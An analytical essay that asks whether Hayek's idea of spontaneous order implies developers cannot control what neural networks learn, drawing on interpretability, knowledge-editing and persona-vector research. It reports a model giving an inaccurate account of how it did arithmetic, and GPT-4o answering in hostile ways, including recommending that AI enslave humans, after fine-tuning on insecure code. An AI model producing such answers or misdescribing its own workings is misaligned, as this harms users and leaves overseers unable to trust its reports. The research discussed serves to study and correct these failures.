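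cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

The researchers found this pattern in the weights and confirmed it by removing parts of the network's activity and measuring the effect. Nobody had programmed the method. The explanation takes a few lines and covers every sum, much as one sentence covers every state of the ring.

Language models are harder to explain. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Single units are hard to interpret, so they trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute has 30 million "features", units that are mostly inactive and tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or rhyming words. For a particular prompt, a program draws a graph of which active features influenced which others on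 the way to the answer. A researcher removes the weak links, groups similar features and labels them. She then tests her interpretation by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

In one case, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is an explanation by Hayek's definition because it identifies what the output depended on and how it would change if that element were different.

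Another prompt asked for 36 + 59. One set of features computed the approximate size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its explanation described the usual school method of carrying the one, which did not match what they had found inside it. This is a small example of Hayek's point that a system's account of itself may be a poor guide to how it works. The reason here need not be a lack of complexity, because the model had learned to explain addition from people's descriptions, separately from learning to add.

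Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, so the figure is not an estimate for prompts in general. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. The method takes as given which earlier words the model attends to and does not explain why. Anthropic also said that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

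Later in 2025 Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, explained one ability of the same model more fully in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. The model starts new lines at the right points in fixed-width text, although it receives tokens and not a count of characters. The researchers first found many separate features, each active over a different range of positions in the line. They then found that these features all lay along a single curve representing how many characters the line has used so far, which gave them a short description to replace the long list. The model compares this curve with a similar one for the width of the line, and starts a new line when the next word won't fit.

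Critics doubt that this will work for most of what a large network does. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that large networks are complex systems like the weather, so researchers should not expect to reduce them to mechanisms simple enough for a person to understand. They recommended studying broad patterns of activity instead. Hayek gave economists similar advice and often used the weather as an example.

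In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more practical problem with sparse autoencoders, which find features in a way similar to Anthropic's method. The team used them to detect harmful intent in users' requests, but a much simpler tool, a weighted sum of the network's activity fitted to labelled examples, worked better. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result shows that a description people find easy to read can leave out information that matters for a task, but it does not show that the features are wrong.

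### Is the obstacle one of principle?

The difficulties in these studies are mostly practical in Hayek's sense. Researchers need better ways to describe attention, substitutes that leave less out, and faster ways to interpret graphs. None of these difficulties arises because a human brain is less complex than the network, or because a mind is trying to predict itself. The researchers are outside the network, and it does not receive their forecasts.

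Another limit in principle, independent of Hayek's argument, could lead to the same conclusion. A network may have learned many things that have no short description. Von Neumann suspected that for some of the brain's abilities, such as seeing that two shapes are alike, the simplest description might be the brain's wiring itself. If much of a language model is like this, people could read every weight and run every test they liked and still have only an explanation of the principle for most of what it does.

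The figure of a quarter cannot settle whether Hayek's limit applies, because a poor tool and a network without short descriptions would produce the same failures. There is some evidence that how far people can explain a network depends partly on how they train it. In November 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models in which most weights had to be zero. For a set of simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of each network that could still do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. However, such networks take much more compute to train, and the ones in the study were far less capable than leading models.

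## Does the link to Hayek show that learned AI cognition is a spontaneous order beyond detailed control?

Developers do not set the weights of a large neural network by hand, and so far they can explain only part of what a finished one does. Hayek described markets in similar terms, as orders that no official could arrange in detail. Since his own network of nerves also forms without an arranger, and Rosenblatt cited it, it is tempting to combine these points into one argument:

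1. Hayek's mind is a network that forms itself, and nobody arranged it.
2. Artificial neural networks descend from his theory, or resemble the network it describes.
3. What they learn is therefore a spontaneous order.
4. Nobody controls the details of a spontaneous order.
5. Developers therefore lack detailed control over what an AI system learns.

"Detailed control" means being able to specify in advance, or change at will, the particular things a system learns. A dog's owner may train it to sit on command but be unable to choose which noises frighten it, so she controls some of its general behaviour but lacks detailed control. The first step of the argument describes Hayek's theory accurately, so the argument depends on the other four.

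### Who argues this?

Nobody seems to have published all five steps as a single argument, but several writers accept large parts of it. Dean Ball comes closest in *On AI "Black Boxes"*, where he calls neural networks "prototypical examples of emergent orders" and says developers grow them more than they design them. Ball learned about such orders from Hayek's work on markets and soon applied the idea to crystals, evolution and brains. He does not mention *The Sensory Order* or Rosenblatt, so in effect he starts at step 3.

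Ball's conclusion is mainly about explanation. He expects that people will never fully explain even a network far simpler than today's leading models. He supports this with an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who calls a system computationally irreducible if the only way to work out what it will do is to go through all its steps. But Ball also believes that careful engineering will make neural networks fairly, perhaps very, predictable, so he would accept step 5 only in a mild form.

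*Spontaneous Order*, an anonymous entry in the You On AI Field Guide, calls a modern AI system a grown order in Hayek's precise sense, because its abilities come from training and people have to discover them afterwards. The entry is a weak source, but it makes the important reservation that a company owns an AI system and can direct it as a unit, which nobody can do with a market.

*The Hayek Effect*, a popular article in Holistic News, gives the historical half of the argument. It calls Hayek's idea prophetic and traces it from *The Sensory Order* through Rosenblatt to today's language models. Nie Riming and Xi Xican's Chinese article in Caixin, *超越“苦涩的教训”* (2026), begins with a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers had repeatedly failed when they wrote human knowledge into machines, and had succeeded when they supplied data, computing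 power and a general method of learning. Nie and Xi describe the successful approach as letting regularities "grow" out of experience. They compare the two approaches with legal codes and case law, and with the market's invisible hand.

### Descent and resemblance

Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, write that Hayek helped lay the foundations of the connectionist approach to AI. Mariutti (2025) notes that Rosenblatt acknowledged a debt to Hayek in 1961. Both probably overstate Hayek's influence, but even a large influence would not show that learned AI cognition is a spontaneous order beyond detailed control. A choreographer could study a flock of starlings, in which each bird reacts only to its neighbours, and then tell her dancers exactly where to stand. A spontaneous order would have inspired the dance, but she would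 still have planned it in detail. Conversely, a market can be a spontaneous order even if nobody in it has heard of Hayek.

The second step therefore has to rest on the resemblance between Hayek's network and today's networks. They share a good deal, but developers train most of today's networks towards an objective that people chose, and Hayek's theory has no such objective. This difference is a problem for the argument, which depends on nobody having arranged the machines, just as nobody arranged minds.

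Some artificial networks are closer to Hayek's than others. Dvořák's *Mozek se organizuje sám, vědci proto učí stejnému principu i umělou inteligenci* reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study published in October 2026. The researchers started with randomly connected units and gave them simple rules for changing their connections, including the familiar rule that units active together strengthen their links. The units gradually formed recurring structures, which became building blocks for circuits that could recognise patterns and classify images. According to Dvořák, the model did about as well as networks trained by the usual methods.

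Hayek would have recognised much of this. He had no demonstration that his rule of joint activity could produce a working classifier, and here a related rule helped to produce one. Much of the learning happened without the researchers' direct involvement, but they still wrote the rules and chose the task.

### The case for a spontaneous order

Sternberg (2025), in *Spontaneous Order*, requires that no coordinator has arranged the pattern, and what a trained network learns seems to meet that condition. Nobody had programmed the trigonometry used by the network that learned to add hours on a clock. Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, fixed the task but not the method, and found that small changes in a network's design or its random starting weights could lead it to a quite different procedure for the same sums.

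Learned AI cognition can still count as a spontaneous order even though people wrote the learning rule. Hayek allowed for designed rules so long as the designer could not know the circumstances that determine the details, and a developer who collects trillions of words cannot know most of what they contain.

The training text strengthens the case for calling learned AI cognition a spontaneous order. Language is a standard example of such an order, and millions of people wrote the text for their own purposes, such as getting help with an essay or reviewing a kettle. Much of what the model learns therefore comes from an order that nobody planned, whether or not the model itself counts as one.

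### The case for a made order

*Emergence* (2025) uses a different test. It treats spontaneous order as another name for self-organisation and requires that no external agent cause the order. Its example is a city where the government sets no policy on bread, yet a loaf nearly always costs between $4 and $5 and shortages are rare. Economists would say the cause of this stability lies inside the system.

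Now suppose (this part of the example is new) that an official visits every bakery each morning and moves its price slightly towards $4.50. Prices might settle in the same range, but the market would no longer be their only cause. Training by backpropagation is similar. The program making the corrections contains no description of what the network is learning, but it still pushes all the weights towards a target that somebody chose.

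A further difficulty is Hayek's condition that the rules must not depend on a common purpose, since a training objective looks very much like one. One can fairly reply that in the first stage of training, predicting the next token is such a general aim that it leaves almost everything open, much as contract law leaves traders free to buy what they like. This reply is much less convincing for later stages, in which developers reward particular kinds of answer.

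Developers also decide which text to leave out, when to stop, and which finished network to keep. Such choices can determine the result without setting a single weight. Suppose that one training run in ten produces a network with some trait a developer wants. If she trains twenty networks from different random starts, the chance that at least one has the trait is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

She tests all twenty, keeps a suitable one and deletes the others. The network has the trait because she wanted it, though she could not say which connections produce it. Twenty complete training runs would cost too much for the largest models, but developers can compare many versions of the cheaper final stages.

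It is also unclear whether the supposed order is the training process or the trained model. Sternberg describes spontaneous orders as self-adjusting. If anything here is self-adjusting, it is mainly the training process, and the released model, with its fixed weights, is more like a product of that process. Even a system that kept adapting might not qualify. diZerega (2025), in *Developing Hayekian Insights on Social Science*, treats spontaneous orders as a special subset of complex adaptive systems, and thinks it was a mistake to count culture, language and common law as spontaneous orders.

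Building a market inside the machine would not show that its cognition is beyond detailed control either. In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum built a learning system named Hayek out of many small programs. The programs bid for the right to act, paid their bids to the previous winner, and earned money when the system solved a problem such as stacking blocks. No central program directed them, but Baum decided that stacking blocks would earn money.

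### Breeding and gardening

Many familiar things are partly grown and partly made. In his Nobel lecture, Hayek advised people who deal with complex orders to act less like a craftsman, who shapes his product directly, and more like a gardener, who provides suitable conditions for plants to grow. A pear tree tied to a wall grows by itself, and the gardener does not control where each leaf appears, but the tree is flat because he chose that general shape.

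Breeding is closer to training, because a breeder repeatedly selects for a result. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness. He chose the parents in each generation by how they behaved towards people, without knowing which genes were responsible. The foxes became tame, and some also had floppy ears, curly tails or patches of white fur. Later researchers pointed out that farmed foxes already had some of these features before the experiment, so selection for tameness may not have caused all of them. Still, a breeder who selects for one trait may get others with it.

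These cases suggest that the details of a trained network grew, while people chose its purpose. The Field Guide calls AI "a cosmos packed into a taxis". Hayek's two categories don't force a choice between these descriptions, because he often had whole organisations and whole markets in mind, where the aim and the arrangement are easier to separate. One can therefore accept step 3 as a claim about how the weights got their values but reject it as a claim about the whole system, since an owner can still control something that grew, as when cutting down a garden hedge.

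### Can developers specify what a network will learn?

Examples alone rarely determine what a learner will infer from them. The numbers 2, 4, 8 fit the rule "double each time", which gives 16 next, but they also fit the formula *n*² − *n* + 2, which gives 14. The same problem arises on a much larger scale in a neural network, since many different sets of weights can fit the same training data and produce different outputs for new cases. Developers choose the examples, but the network's design and training procedure help determine how it generalizes from them.

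*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes a striking case of this. The researchers took GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI had already trained to behave well, and trained it further on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. On eight selected questions about other subjects, about 20% of the retrained model's answers were misaligned, meaning roughly hostile or harmful in ways its developers would not want. Some recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

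The researchers had chosen all 6,000 examples, and none was about enslaving anyone. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) mentions a survey of experts, conducted before Betley's paper came out, that showed the result was highly unexpected. This is good evidence that people who control the training data can still fail to foresee what a model will learn from it.

The same experiment also shows that a small change in the data can have a large effect. In another version, the code was just as insecure, but the user explained that she needed it for a class on computer security. Training on these examples did not make the model broadly misaligned. Apparently it mattered whether the assistant was deceiving someone, which an experimenter can change once she thinks of it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI later reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025)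 that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour.

### Can they alter what it has learned?

Developers can sometimes control a detail of a grown order, such as a single fact stored in a language model. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found where a small change to a model's weights could replace one stored association with another. After they edited the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it could continue texts about the tower as though the tower stood there.

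But a developer who edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would also have to change which country the model places it in and which river it puts nearby. Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing*, tested whether edited models got such related facts right and found that the editing methods often failed to make consistent changes. A developer can therefore change one fact without being able to change everything that should change with it.

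General traits are in some ways easier to deal with than facts. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, started with a trait such as flattery and had a program write instructions that encourage or discourage it. They recorded the network's average activity while it produced flattering answers and while it produced answers without flattery, and subtracted one from the other:

*v* = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

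The difference *v* is the "persona vector". For example, with only two units, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) would give the vector (2, 0), so only the first unit distinguishes the two kinds of answer. If the activity at some moment is (2.5, 4), subtracting half the vector changes it to (1.5, 4), which should make flattery less likely. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers.

The researchers tested vectors for flattery, malice and making things up in two models, with about 7 billion and 8 billion parameters. They then trained the models further on various datasets. The further this training moved a model's activity along a vector, the more strongly the model tended to show that trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The vectors also helped to identify data likely to cause problems before training.

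Subtracting a vector from a finished model reduced the trait but could make the model worse at other tasks. Adding the vector during training worked better. The vector already shifted the model's activity towards the trait, so training changed the weights less in that direction, and the model had moved less towards the trait once the researchers removed the vector.

These results weaken the inference from "grown" to "beyond control". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses "emergent" more strictly than people who apply it to any ability nobody specified. In the stricter sense, which comes from complexity science, a higher-level property emerges when a few variables can replace a description of many separate parts. For example, a thermostat controls a room's temperature without controlling any particular molecule. If a trait such as flattery corresponds to one direction in a network's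 activity, it is emergent in roughly this sense, and that makes it easier to control.

A researcher still has to name a trait before she can look for its vector. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported on using AI systems as automated researchers to try to correct ten target failures in what models had learned. Such automation could make correction much easier, but it would not by itself let a developer specify everything in advance, because someone has to find a failure, or think to look for it, before it can become a target.

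### What one can do to a network but not to a market

A network can be unplanned in all the ways a market is and still be much easier to deal with.

| | Market | Breeding | Training a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone set an aim for the whole? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does anyone choose all the details? | No | No | No |
| Can someone copy it exactly? | No | Not normally | Yes |
| Can someone halt it and return to an earlier state? | No | Only partly | Yes, with a saved copy |
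| Can someone repeat its history with one change? | No | No | Yes, at a cost |

A developer can copy a network, change one copy, put the same questions to both, and delete the changed copy if it does worse. An official who wants to know what a rent freeze would do to Vienna can't test it on a copy of the city. He can study other cities, but they differ in many ways besides the freeze, and if he imposes the freeze and dislikes the result, he can't restore last year's market.

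Hayek's warning against isolated commands applies no more to adjusting a network's weights than to brain surgery, because weights, unlike people, have no plans that a command could override. Reducing a weight from 0.8 to 0.6 may make the network worse, but the developer can measure whether it does.

Testing has limits, however. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each independent conversation, the chance of missing it in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, 1,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time:

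0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If a model fails in a particular way about once in 10,000 responses, a developer would need about 30,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. A model with millions of users could produce it every day. Failures that depend on an unusual request are even harder to find, since random tests may never include that request. Retraining can correct only failures that people know about, and even someone with unlimited copies of a network may not know which requests to test.

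Copying can also reduce control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can keep running or retraining the model, and the company cannot recall those copies. A company that keeps the weights private can switch off its model, but it cannot undo what people have already done with the model's answers.

Many AI systems interacting with their users are therefore a better candidate for a spontaneous order than the inside of a single network. Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison (2025), in *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI*, apply the idea to how people develop AI through decentralised experiments, collaboration and changing norms. The Cosmos Institute suggests in *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* that AI systems could become an important social order alongside markets and science if they are decentralised.

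In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) contrasts centrally controlled AI with markets and with science, where researchers set many of their own questions and correct one another. He fears that if everyone consults AI with the same built-in picture of the world, people will have fewer chances to discover that the picture is wrong. Koralus seems to classify AI in the opposite way from Ball because he is writing about who controls a network, while Ball is writing about what happens inside it.

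### Does anyone need Hayek to reach the conclusion?

The evidence above supports a moderate version of step 5. Developers can't specify in advance most of the particular things a large model will learn, though they can alter some of them and often shape its general behaviour. None of this evidence depends on Hayek. Betley's result would be the same if Hayek had never written about markets or Rosenblatt had never read him.

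Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs’ abilities emergent?*, argues for step 5 directly from how networks work. He writes of "creation without understanding" and attributes it to the nonlinear and partly random processes on which neural networks rely. In his view, these processes make it impossible to derive a whole network's behaviour analytically, whereas a symbolic program's behaviour can be derived this way. The evidence here does not require such a strong claim, and researchers have derived some behaviour of small networks from their weights.

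Hayek's psychology, unlike his economics, gives a general reason to expect narrow training to have wider effects. In his network, learning about one item spreads to others that share connections with it. This also suggests why the wider effects need not follow logic. A change spreads along whatever connections happen to exist, and these may link insecure code to malice more strongly than they link the Eiffel Tower to its nearest river. Hayek could not have predicted either result, though, and this explanation of them is only a conjecture.

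Hayek's idea of pattern prediction is also useful. A researcher who uses a persona vector to screen training data may be able to predict that a model will flatter people more, even if she can't predict the exact sentences. She can then test the prediction on a copy of the model before release.

### An unplanned order can be a bad one

Some writers use Hayek instead to argue against central control over AI's values. In *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety* (City Journal, September 2026), Adam Thierer compares people who treat alignment as a problem to be computed with the planners who treated society as one. He asks whose values an aligned system would have, and who would have the authority to impose them. The essay *What do we want AI to align to?* (2025) points out that a model aligned with the values of a few hundred years ago would seem badly misaligned today, and argues that a fixed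 target is bound to fail "much like central economic planning".

These are serious objections to letting one government or company settle everyone's values, but they give a developer no reason to leave alone whatever a network happened to learn. Both writers want to protect the spontaneous order of human society, and a network trained by one company is not a society. If the developer does nothing, the network still reflects the data and the objective she chose.

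Hayek had reasons for thinking that markets often serve people well. Traders can refuse a bad bargain, and losses discourage firms from making things nobody wants. Even so, in Cato Unbound's *The Light “Between the Lines” Is Doing All the Work* (2009), Timothy Sandefur, who admires much of Hayek's work, objects to Hayek's attempts to draw conclusions about what is good from the idea of spontaneous order. The case for markets has to rest on what they do for people, and Hayek's reasons don't apply to a network's weights, which don't make bargains or lose money.

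Wood and colleagues count conspiracy networks and violent militias among "perverse" emergent orders. They think AI can strengthen such groups by making persuasive material cheaper to produce and spreading it further. A rumour can ruin someone's reputation even if nobody planned it. Similarly, GPT-4o recommended enslaving humans in answers that nobody at OpenAI or on Betley's team had written.
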